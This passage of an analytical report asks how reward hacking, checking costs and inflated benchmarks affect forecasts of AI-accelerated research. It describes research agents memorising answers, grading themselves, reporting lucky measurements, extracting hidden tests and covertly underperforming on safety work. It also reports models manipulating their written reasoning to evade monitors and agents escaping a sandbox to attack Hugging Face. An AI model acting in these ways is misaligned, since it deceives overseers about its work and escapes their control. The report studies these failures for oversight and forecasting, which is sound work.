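For the second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues set aside 107 recordings as a held-out test and told both agents about it. They also removed the correct answers from the failure reports and isolated the runs from one another, because one Codex run had read the work of earlier runs. The memorised answers disappeared. They made all four changes at once, so the study cannot show which mattered most.

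Codex still reported better scores than its programs achieved on held-out recordings. Its best program had an error of 0.0082 on the recordings Codex could practise on and 0.0793 on the held-out ones. Claude Code's best program had errors of 0.0441 and 0.0796. On the practice recordings, Claude Code's error was more than five times Codex's, but on the held-out recordings the two errors were almost equal.

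The share of a reported gain that is false depends on the scale used to measure it. Compared with the blank program, Codex removed 99.6% of the error on the practice recordings and 96% on the held-out ones, so on this scale the exaggeration was small. But forecasting models multiply efficiency gains, so the relevant measure is how many times the error halved. It halved almost eight times on the practice recordings and fewer than five times on the held-out ones, which means more than 40% of the reported progress on that scale was false.

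Even so, the work was valuable. The best agent-written program's error on held-out data was about a tenth that of the app's existing hand-built program, and the new program now runs in the app. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the old program, which nobody had optimised for this score.

Codex's extra experiments did not harm the core of its method either. On the first two jobs, detecting and separating verses, it had a lower held-out error than Claude Code (0.085 against 0.121) and more consistent results. Askarbekuly and colleagues had expected the opposite. But one Codex program accepted a recording it should have rejected, and that mistake added 0.5 to its score because the test contained only two such recordings. The researchers label Claude Code a "generalizer" and Codex a "metric-maximizer", but warn that three runs on one task are weak evidence of how either agent behaves elsewhere.

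### Open-ended research is more exposed

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, compared different kinds of research work directly. They gave 17 language models one attempt at each of 38 tasks, with instructions to reach a target score that neither suggested nor prohibited reward hacking. Eighteen tasks required a specific working program, such as faster low-level code. The other 20 covered more of the research process, including designing an evaluation or reporting findings, and allowed claims that leave little trace in the code.

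Models hacked 2.9% of the attempts at specific programs and 30.5% of the open-ended ones. Every model hacked at least three tasks, but hacking depended much more on the task than on the model. In one open-ended task, every model that took part built its own evaluation and graded itself, so a single badly protected task could account for up to 17 of the 105 hacks.

The hacks also tended to come late. Huang and colleagues looked for the first sign of gaming in 57 hacked runs and found it in 51, at a median of 71% of the way through the run. About half of these cases began when the agent noticed something exploitable, such as exposed test labels, which could happen at any time. But the late timing fits a pattern in other studies. Codex memorised answers after its ordinary improvements had slowed, and the models in Epoch AI's trial began rerunning near-identical experiments after failing to find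 a new training technique. Agents may be most likely to produce false gains when real ones become hard to find.

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five AI papers from 2025 conferences, removed each paper's new method from its code, and asked agents to invent something that beat the older methods. Their main agent, which used GPT-5, made a real gain over them in 1 of 15 runs.

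A separate AI inspector then read the logs, code changes and reported results for signs of cheating. It flagged 11 of 25 runs (44%) by a simple agent, and a manual review confirmed all 11. The inspected runs include incomplete ones, so 44% is not a rate for finished research. The inspector flagged none of the 17 runs by Claude Code and Codex, but it left 14 of them for human review.

The lack of flags does not mean those runs were free of problems. Garikaparthi and colleagues rejected one Claude Code result on a task that matches pictures with captions. One configuration found the right caption for a picture 79.0% of the time, and another found the right picture for a caption 79.26% of the time. Both figures were accurate, but the agent reported them as the performance of one method. Each configuration was right only 0.1% of the time in the other direction.

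### Finding the false step

Studies like these depend on AI judges, which miss some hacks. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HackBench, a benchmark that measures how well AI models can locate hacks. It contains records of 169 research runs, each with at least one hack. The model being tested reads a whole record and has to name the commands that belong to a hack. The median record is more than a million characters long and has 264 commands, only one of which is part of a hack.

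The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of the hacked commands in an average run, and 70% of the commands it flagged were hacks. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 64.9 out of 100, while the other seven models scored between 32 and 61. Identifying the exact command is harder than deciding that a run looks suspicious, so these figures understate how well AI judges can screen whole runs. Still, a hacking rate based only on AI judges could be too low.

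HackBench can't show how common hacking is, because every run in it contains a hack. Only 41 of the runs contain natural hacks. Li and colleagues had an AI model insert hacks into the other 128, because agents rarely hacked when their instructions explicitly prohibited it. This seems to conflict with BaitBench, where a warning barely helped. The choice of models may explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues generated their runs with GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, and an OpenAI model also responded best to BaitBench's warning. The shortcuts in BaitBench also look more like ordinary data analysis than hacks such as editing the scoring program do.

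### Lucky measurements

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports two kinds of reward hack that the company had not seen before in its AI research tasks. In a task on speeding up the training of a language model, Mythos Preview moved the work outside the timed part of the program. In a forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic ran automated checks on every run and excluded the affected ones, and people also reviewed every top-scoring run, so the published results should contain neither hack. The card does not give the number of affected runs.

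In another case, from everyday work at Anthropic, a user asked Mythos Preview to make a program run faster. After it finished optimising, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated identical code to try to get a better measurement. In its notes, it described this as "same code, lucky measurement". It recorded a time of 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its notes listed a stable median of about 7.58. Anthropic describes the faster time as an outlier of about two standard deviations.

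This is the same effect as in the earlier example of an agent that reports the best of twenty noisy runs. The expected best result keeps improving with the number of runs, even though the program stays the same. Anthropic's figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.054 microseconds. If the times follow a normal distribution, the expected results are these:

| Runs of identical code | Expected best time (microseconds) | Apparent improvement |
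|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.58 | 0% |
| 10 | 7.50 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 7.45 | 1.8% |
| 160 | 7.44 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 7.41 | 2.3% |

Ten runs produce almost half the false gain of a thousand, because results quickly become rarer as they get more extreme. Mythos Preview's "new best" was 1.4% below the median. Among 100 identical runs, the chance that at least one falls two standard deviations below the median is about 90%, so the record is no evidence of a faster program. A fresh set of runs would again average about 7.58.

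Research usually compares different changes rather than identical ones, so some of the apparent gain is real. Suppose that the true effects of the changes vary around zero with a standard deviation of τ, and that measurement noise has a standard deviation of σ. If both follow normal distributions and the agent picks the change with the best result, the expected share of the gain that is real is

real share = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

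Suppose an agent tests 100 changes to a training procedure, and the true effects (τ) and measurement noise (σ) both have a standard deviation of 1%. The best change will appear to gain about 3.5% on average, and half of that will be real. Later in the project, the agent has used up the large improvements, so the true effects have a standard deviation of only 0.5%, while the noise stays at 1%. The best of 100 changes will then appear to gain 2.8%, but only about 0.6% will be real. The reported gain has fallen by a fifth and the real gain by more than two thirds. An agent can therefore report more false progress as a project matures, even if it is as honest as before.

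If the agent tests every change four times and averages the results, the noise halves and the real share in the later stage rises from 20% to 50%, but the tests need four times as much compute. Trying more changes does not alter the real share in this calculation, because a wider search also finds better changes.

### Worse work without a false claim

Agents can also reduce research output by doing less than they can. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model covertly did worse on some safety research. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities research. The company's monitors mostly missed this.

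The loss falls outside capabilities research, the work that drives the feedback loop in the forecasting models, so a forecaster has no reason to subtract it from the research speedup. It matters more for whether safety research can keep up, and it is a warning about relying on monitors to notice bad work. OpenAI had already found that models of the Astra class could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning, although mostly in tests where the models were instructed to try.

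### From hacking rates to accepted results

A forecaster needs to know what share of the results a laboratory accepts and builds on are false, and how much of its recorded progress comes from those false results. None of these studies measures either quantity. BaitBench measures propensity, or how often agents take shortcuts planted in their tasks. Huang and colleagues planted none, but they too counted hacks in agents' submissions, before any laboratory had decided whether to use the results. Anthropic's follow-up of claimed research wins comes closer, because it covers results from the company's own work.

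Getting from propensity to accepted results takes at least three more numbers: how often a shortcut is available, how many false gains pass the company's checks, and how many real gains the agents find. Consider 100 research projects in which 20 offer a shortcut. If agents take it at BaitBench's average rate of 57%, they report about 11 false gains. The other inputs in this example are invented:

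| Real gains among the 100 projects | False share of accepted gains if checks catch 90% | False share if checks catch 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4% | 16% |
| 5 | 19% | 53% |

The same propensity to hack can make anywhere from 4% to 53% of reported gains false. Better checks lower this share but take more time and compute. The number of real gains matters just as much. When agents rarely succeed, as in ResearchGym, even a few undetected hacks can make up a large part of the apparent successes. A forecaster who cut research output by 57% would be assuming that every project has a shortcut and that every check fails.

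The share of results that are false also differs from the share of progress that is false. The Quran program contained a large real improvement and a smaller false one, so counting the whole result as either true or false would be wrong. When gains multiply, a forecaster would have to compare each reported factor with its held-out counterpart, as in the calculation with halvings.

Differences between tasks are more informative than the average rates. In Huang and colleagues' study, agents hacked open-ended research tasks about ten times as often as tasks that required a specific program. If real laboratories show a similar difference, false gains should reduce coding uplift less than they reduce the speedup from automating research taste. In the AI Futures Model, most of the loss would then come after the Automated Coder milestone.

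## How much of the time saved goes back into checking?

Checking takes people's time and experiment compute. The time people spend checking caps the speedup, and repeating experiments uses up a limited compute budget.

### The speed limit set by human checking

Suppose a job takes a person 100 hours, and agents take over a share *f* of it. The person still checks the agents' work, which takes a fraction *c* of the time that doing the work by hand would have taken. The job now needs 100 × (1 − f) hours for the tasks left to the person and 100 × f × c hours for checking, so

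speedup = 1 / [(1 − f) + f × c]

Amdahl's law, with a term added for checking, gives the saving in human time on a fixed list of tasks. Kwa's model treats this saving as parallel uplift. If agents do 80% of a 100-hour project and nobody needs to check their work, 20 hours remain and the speedup is 5x. If checking their work takes a fifth as long as doing it by hand, it adds 16 hours and the speedup falls to 2.8x.

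Rejected work reduces the speedup further. If a share *q* of outputs fails the check and agents retry until one passes, the person does an average of 1 / (1 − q) checks per accepted output. If half of the outputs fail, checking takes 32 hours instead of 16, and the speedup is about 1.9x. This assumes that each retry is as likely to pass as the first attempt. If the person instead does the task by hand after one failure, the job takes 76 hours and the speedup is 1.3x.

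| Share of work automated | Free checking | c = 0.05 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.2, half of outputs fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2x | 1.9x | 1.8x | 1.7x | 1.4x |
| 80% | 5x | 4.2x | 3.6x | 2.8x | 1.9x |
| 95% | 20x | 10.3x | 6.9x | 4.2x | 2.3x |
| 99% | 100x | 16.8x | 9.2x | 4.8x | 2.5x |
| 100% | no limit | 20x | 10x | 5x | 2.5x |

If people check the agents' work, and checking a task takes a fraction c of the time the task originally took, the speedup cannot exceed 1/c, even when agents do everything else. Checking therefore greatly reduces the gain from more capable agents. Going from 80% to 99% automation multiplies the speedup by 20 if checking takes no time, but only by 1.7 if it takes a fifth of the original time. At 80% automation and that checking time, halving the length of each check would bring the speedup to 3.6x, as would halving the share of tasks left to people.

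Using a single value of *c* for all tasks probably understates the checking time in the last stages of automation. Companies can most easily hand over tasks with a pass-or-fail test, and the rest are harder to judge. Agents also hack open-ended research tasks more often than precisely specified ones. If checks take a twentieth of the original time for the first 80% of the work and a fifth for the next 19%, then 99% automation gives a speedup of about 11x, compared with 17x if checks take a twentieth throughout.

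### Repeating experiments on a fixed budget

Reading an agent's code will not reveal whether a 1% gain was luck. The average of *n* runs has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is the variation from run to run. Suppose a company accepts a change only if its average result is at least two standard errors better than the old recipe, whose performance the company already knows well. It also wants to miss no more than about 2% of the changes that really work. It then needs enough runs to put the true gain δ four standard errors above zero:

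n = 16 × (σ / δ)²

If σ is 1%, confirming a 1% gain takes 16 runs, and confirming a 0.5% gain takes 64. If the company also has to remeasure the old recipe for each comparison, the total quadruples.

The next table shows how much progress 400 confirmation runs can confirm if every candidate change is real. Halving the typical gain cuts confirmed progress to about an eighth, because each smaller gain takes more runs to confirm and adds less once confirmed.

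| True gain per change | Runs to confirm one change | Changes confirmed with 400 runs | Combined improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 100 | 7.2x |
| 1% | 16 | 25 | 1.28x |
| 0.5% | 64 | 6 | 1.03x |
| 0.25% | 256 | 1 | 1.0025x |

Agents that produce ideas quickly leave less of this budget for testing each one. A company with 10 candidate changes can give each one 40 runs, which is enough to confirm gains of about 0.6%. If agents propose 100 changes with the same compute, each gets 4 runs, and the company can only confirm gains of 2% or more. The extra ideas still help if a few have large effects, since the company can drop weak candidates early and spend more runs on promising ones. It can also reduce noise with larger test sets, or test on smaller models, although results from small models do not always carry over to large ones.

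In Greenblatt's conversion, experiment compute has an exponent of 0.45, so if a company spent half of its experiment compute on confirming results, research would go about 27% slower. But companies' compute budgets aren't fixed. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but its compute had also grown significantly. It expects compute to become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks shrink.

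### A company that doubled its code output

The closest evidence on human checking comes from ordinary software engineering. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the main code.

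The company reached the goal in the tenth month. Active developers' average rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month, but AI does not explain all of this rise. When He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same calendar months, their main estimate of the gain was 1.46x, and other statistical methods gave smaller figures.

Developers with a public target for pull requests might meet it by splitting the same work into more pieces, an example of Goodhart's law. The researchers looked for signs of this and found that the median pull request instead grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. These results indicate that gaming was unlikely, but He and colleagues point out that the checks do not measure how much the added code accomplishes.

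The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many to review. The company coped mainly by having software do the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

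Given the growth in volume, these shares imply that about nine times as many pull requests went through without human review. The number that received a written human comment rose by about 13% per active developer. If the company had required written comments on the same share of pull requests as before, and reviewers had commented on no more than they did, output per developer would have grown by about 13% instead of doubling. This is an extreme case, since the company could have moved people from writing code to reviewing it, but it shows how much a measured speedup can depend on a company's willingness to review a smaller share of its code.

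The reduction in human review did no visible harm. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the old review may have had little value, or automated review may have replaced it well. He et al. conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. Counting reversals misses defects that nobody has noticed and gives little indication of whether the code will be hard to maintain. It would be an even weaker test in AI research, because a change that produces a false gain usually runs without errors and gives nobody a reason to remove it.

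Where people did review the code carefully, pull requests took longer to complete. After the mandate, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Among all pull requests that received written human comments, the slowest tenth had once taken more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked near 114 hours in 2025 and was around 73 hours in 2026. These figures include waiting time, so they don't measure *c*, but they suggest that human review slowed under the load.

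### From lines of code to releases

Code is only an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how much of the increase remains at the end of the process. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. The figures below combine the effects of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

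| Output per developer | Change after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between the two. This number measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, and 0.25 means not easily. If the output of the previous stage (A) and human effort (H) have equal weight, the formula is

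output = [½ × A^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3)]^(−1/3)

With human effort unchanged, doubling A raises output by 21%, and increasing A without limit raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but output has a ceiling whatever the weights when the elasticity is below 1. The AI Futures Model's value of ρ gives coding labor and experiment compute an elasticity of about 0.87. Those are different inputs, but in that model a shortage of one limits the gains from the other much less than it does here.

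If developers worked the same hours as before, 1.3 times as many releases means each release took about 77% of the human time it used to. Only part of that time is checking, because somebody also has to decide what to build, prepare the release and support its users. Releases may also have become larger, in which case counting them understates the gain.

App store data offer some evidence against that more favourable reading. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large marketplaces and found more new apps overall, but no increase in total use of new apps during their first three months. Low quality could explain this, as could the time people need to discover new apps. The coding data also come mostly from public projects, whereas an AI company can reorganise its staff around a bottleneck. For a forecaster, the choice of measure is the main concern, because a multiplier based on code output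 could be more than twice as high as one based on finished products.

### Supervision and disruption at OpenAI

OpenAI's report on its own research gives a rough upper limit on how closely people supervise agents there. At 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, a researcher who did nothing but supervise could spend at most about 19 minutes on each hour of an agent's running time. The limit on *c* could be higher or lower, because an agent may do more or less in an hour than a person would.

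People also step in while agents are working. Over the six months to July 2026, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. OpenAI does not report how long the interventions took or how many were corrections rather than new instructions. It also used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Those tasks may well need the most checking, so leaving them out probably makes agents look easier to supervise than they are.

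Spending on agents is less of an obstacle. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI processing a day at public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Researchers still set priorities and judge which results to pursue, and high-level planning accounts for very little of what agents produce. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a similar division of labor, with some components of AI research becoming automated while people stay involved. Google found that research as a whole had not accelerated significantly.

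Agents can also take up researchers' time by causing security problems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that the company paused some training in response. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the system running its training environments, then restored it with new restrictions. Reinforcement learning, a training method based on trial and error, stopped for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. From July 20 to August 6, most of the compute used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models went to testing the new safety and security measures.

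A separate restriction on August 7 provides a cleaner measurement. OpenAI confined Astra to more secure research environments after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of GPUs working on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number working on other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class work had used about a quarter of the GPUs in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

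A forecaster who looked only at total compute would therefore see almost no loss. But researchers had presumably put that compute into Astra because they thought it was most useful there, so they probably valued the replacement work less. OpenAI's figures do not include the value of the Astra work or of the work that replaced it. They do show that a company can move compute quickly when it restricts one line of work, which makes a sudden halt to research less likely.

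### Can AI take over the checking?

The ceiling of 1/c applies only while people do the checking, and AI companies are already giving much of that work to AI. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed code change before it can be merged. Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. This is an improvement, because skilled engineers had missed these bugs, but the other two thirds would still have got through.

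Better agents also produce less work that people have to reject. On the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic, Claude's success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. If every failure leads to another attempt and another check, the average number of checks per accepted result would have fallen from about 3.8 to 1.3, which alone would cut checking time by about two thirds. But a Claude model judged the sessions, and it counted one as a success if the agent clearly completed the task without needing corrections. A false result could pass if neither the user nor the judge noticed it.

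*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on bugs that people had already confirmed. The test used 1,000 code changes from 98 public projects. In half of them, a human reviewer had caught the bug before merging, and in the other half somebody had found it later. Counting only its five most important comments, the best reviewer, based on Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs. A Claude model from five months earlier found 47.7%. On average, a review by the newer model took about 10 minutes and cost $2.97, far less than an engineer's time would cost.

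People and AI caught some different bugs. Human reviewers had found 50% of them, a share fixed by the test's design, and the two together would have found 82.1%. A company that replaced its human reviewers with the best AI reviewer would miss 28% of these bugs, compared with 18% if it kept both. How much that difference matters depends on how serious the additional missed bugs are.

AI reviewers did worse on large changes and on bugs that were not visible in the changed lines. When Yang and colleagues repeated the test on one large company's private code, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs in the company's code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the public projects. Errors in AI research are often hard to see in the changed lines too, because the code may do exactly what its author intended while the mistake is in the data or the choice of comparison.

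Thorough AI review can also become expensive. Asking the reviewer to explore further improved detection by up to 5.8% for 10% more money, but using several agents gave a smaller improvement at 5.55 times the cost. In another comparison, more reasoning raised detection from 36% to 57% and made reviews 23 times as expensive. Even cheap review may not free up people's time. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved them no time.

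AI review would raise the ceiling if people could safely skip checking the work it had approved. Suppose it took over three quarters of the checking, so that *c* fell from 0.2 to 0.05. The ceiling would rise from 5x to 20x, and the speedup at 80% automation from 2.8x to 4.2x. If people had to repeat every check because they did not trust the AI reviewer, the figures would stay at 5x and 2.8x. Kahn quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as predicting that confidence in monitoring will increasingly limit AI progress.

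One of the easiest checks is to have another AI system read an agent's written reasoning for signs of shortcuts. Pachocki considers it less and less reliable. According to Kahn, Pachocki warned that advanced models such as Astra can manipulate their written reasoning, and that models can sometimes complete complex, multi-step tasks without writing any.

If agents leave shortcuts out of their written reasoning, a company's AI reviewers could flag fewer problems, and the company could conclude that it needs less checking when the problems are only harder to see. Held-out tests and repeated runs avoid this weakness because they do not depend on the agent's account of its work. But repeated runs use more experiment compute than any other check, so a company that switches from reading agents' reasoning to repeating their runs saves people's time but uses more compute, which is also scarce.

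## Are the benchmark trends behind the forecasts inflated?

The benchmark scores used to calibrate forecasts can be inflated for the same reasons as research results. How much this changes a forecast depends on whether the inflation stays constant from one AI model to the next or grows.

### Level errors and trend errors

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced time horizons, found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent data suggested a doubling time of about four months.

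A *level error* overstates every model's ability by the same factor. If horizons double every four months and the true horizon is always an eighth of the measured one, AI systems reach each true horizon three doublings, or 12 months, later than the measurements suggest. The delay is the same for near and distant milestones:

delay = doubling time × log₂(overstatement)

A *trend error* occurs when the overstatement grows over time. If the measured horizon doubles every 4 months and the overstatement doubles every 20 months, the true horizon doubles every 5 months, because 1/4 − 1/20 = 1/5. Each milestone then takes 25% longer to reach than forecast, so the most distant milestones are delayed by the most months.

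The next table applies both errors to a measured horizon of 12 hours and a milestone of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work.

| Error | True horizon today | True doubling time | Months to the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 hours | 4 months | 30 |
| Level error of 8x | 1.5 hours | 4 months | 42 |
| Trend error from now on | 12 hours | 5 months | 37 |
| Both | 1.5 hours | 5 months | 52 |

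A level error would cancel out if forecasters knew the measured horizon at which companies replace their programmers, because that figure would be exaggerated by the same amount. No company is known to have reached that point, so forecasters have to estimate the threshold from the length of real tasks, and the level error affects the forecast date.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

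SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, with automated tests to check whether a fix works. In March 2026, METR published a study of whether maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, would accept fixes that pass these tests. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. METR did not tell the maintainers which changes were AI-written.

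Maintainers do not always agree with one another, so METR also had them review 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score, compared with 34.9 points before the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would have failed review.

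Maintainers rejected some changes over style or the project's coding standards, and others because they broke something else or did not fix the problem. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The results were similar, so minor objections do not explain the gap.

The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise their work after feedback. METR therefore does not claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable code, and it expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems. In a company, an agent would receive the reviewer's comments and try again, so part of the gap would become time spent on checking. But METR also removed leftover debugging files and told maintainers not to require new tests, which favoured the agents.

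METR also converted both sets of results into time horizons:

| Model | Horizon by automated tests | Horizon by maintainer review | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2x |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 5x |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 9x |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 20x |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 6x to 7x |

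Correcting for a constant sevenfold overstatement of horizons would move a forecast later by about 11 months if horizons double every four months, and by about 20 months if they double every seven. But the benchmark contains mostly short tasks, so these horizons are extrapolated, and nobody has shown that the same factor applies to newer models or to METR's main set of tasks.

The evidence that the trends are inflated is much weaker. Maintainer acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic score (standard error 5.5), but the difference falls to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) among models that were the best available when released. The gap widened by more than 20 points a year in Sphinx and pytest but narrowed in scikit-learn. The time horizon evidence is also inconclusive. The overstatement grew from 2x to 20x over four models and then fell to about 7x, and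 METR's confidence interval for the difference in doubling times is more than 13 years wide.

### Reward hacking in time-horizon measurements

METR's main measurements use a separate suite of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, which are also scored automatically. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model attempts each task six times. AI systems, keyword searches and staff flag runs that look like reward hacking, and several people review them. METR counts confirmed hacks as failures.

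When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, its monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and reviewers confirmed 14 as hacks. Only about 4% of runs were confirmed hacks, but counting them as failures lowered the estimated time horizon from 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. How hacks were counted made a bigger difference for two later models. An AI-generated news report by Smith gives METR's preliminary figures for GPT-5.4, and METR (2026) gives the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol.

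| Model | Hacks count as failures | Hacks count as successes | Difference at a four-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.75 hours | 3.8 hours | 2 months |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 13 hours | 5 months |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | more than 270 hours | more than 18 months |

If METR had not corrected for hacking, the time horizon would have appeared to grow much faster across these models. The uncorrected horizon grew about 70-fold in the roughly seven months between the first and last evaluations, doubling about every five weeks, while the corrected one doubled about every three and a half months. Neither rate is a reliable trend, because both are based on three models from one company and have wide margins of error, but the gap between them shows that cheating can distort a trend within months.

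GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. The cheating rate may depend partly on METR's prompts and task wording. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack about 80% of the time on an early version of MirrorCode, another METR benchmark, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026).

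Counting every hack as a failure can also make a model look less capable than it is, because it might have solved some of those tasks without hacking. METR tried excluding the hacked runs, but this removed all the data for several long tasks. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol became 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of its three figures robust. It concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on other benchmarks and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Because this conclusion partly relies on the trend, forecasters cannot treat it as new evidence that the trend has continued.

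Hacking matters most on long tasks, which largely determine the horizons of the best models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined AI agents used inside four companies. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the report found that reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate on tasks that take people more than eight hours. Undetected hacks would raise that share. METR's monitor caught 95% of known hacks by other models in an earlier test, but if a model hides its cheating better, the measured horizon could rise even if METR applies the same rules.

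METR has few long tasks. In January 2026, it enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The best models soon solved most of these too, and METR now considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

A company can also raise its score without cheating on any task. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most in 2025, one to four hours, and that METR had made their topics public. It argues that a company could raise its model's horizon by training on cybersecurity contests, a common topic among those tasks, and might do so inadvertently. METR's checks for hacking would not catch this, because the model really would solve the tasks.

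Faulty tasks can also make a benchmark understate what models can do. METR found seven problematic tasks in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Removing them raised both that model's time horizon and GPT-5's by about 28%, so the faulty tasks had lowered the level of both estimates without changing the comparison between the models.

### A steeper slope or a single jump

Combining many benchmarks makes a forecast less dependent on any one of them. In its card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, based on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that puts test takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks if enough of the benchmarks overlap.

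Anthropic fitted one straight line to its earlier leading models and another to its later ones, trying three dates for the break between them. Depending on the date, the later line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one. Such a wide range is unsurprising, since only a few models had set a new record and the last point had a large margin of error.

Anthropic was most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy to show how far the model exceeded their level, so its estimated position depended mainly on the few hard ones. *How good is Mythos?* used a different selection and found the model only a month or two ahead of the general trend on average. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark, the model was about three months ahead, but it may have memorised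 some of the answers.

After seeing results from later models, Anthropic concluded in the Claude Mythos 5.1 card, published in September 2026, that Mythos Preview had probably shifted the trend upwards once without making later progress faster. Anthropic had earlier measured the old trend at about 13.6 points a year and put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it, a lead of about five months.

These readings lead to very different forecasts. A milestone 30 months away on the old trend would be 16 months away if the slope were 1.86 times as steep, 7 months away if it were 4.3 times as steep, and 25 months away if there were a single five-month jump instead. Even the newer measurements are imprecise, because the confidence interval for Mythos 5.1 covers almost ten months of progress at the old rate.

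The index could still misrepresent research ability if most benchmarks favour the same kind of work. METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release and found it impressive at speeding up the training of a small language model, where the agent gets frequent and precise feedback. METR thought the model's training might have targeted similar tasks. The model remained below expert level on open-ended research and conceptual arguments, where success requires more judgment. If training improves performance on tasks with clear scores more than on other research, the index will rise faster than the ability to automate research as a whole.

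### Getting it right every time

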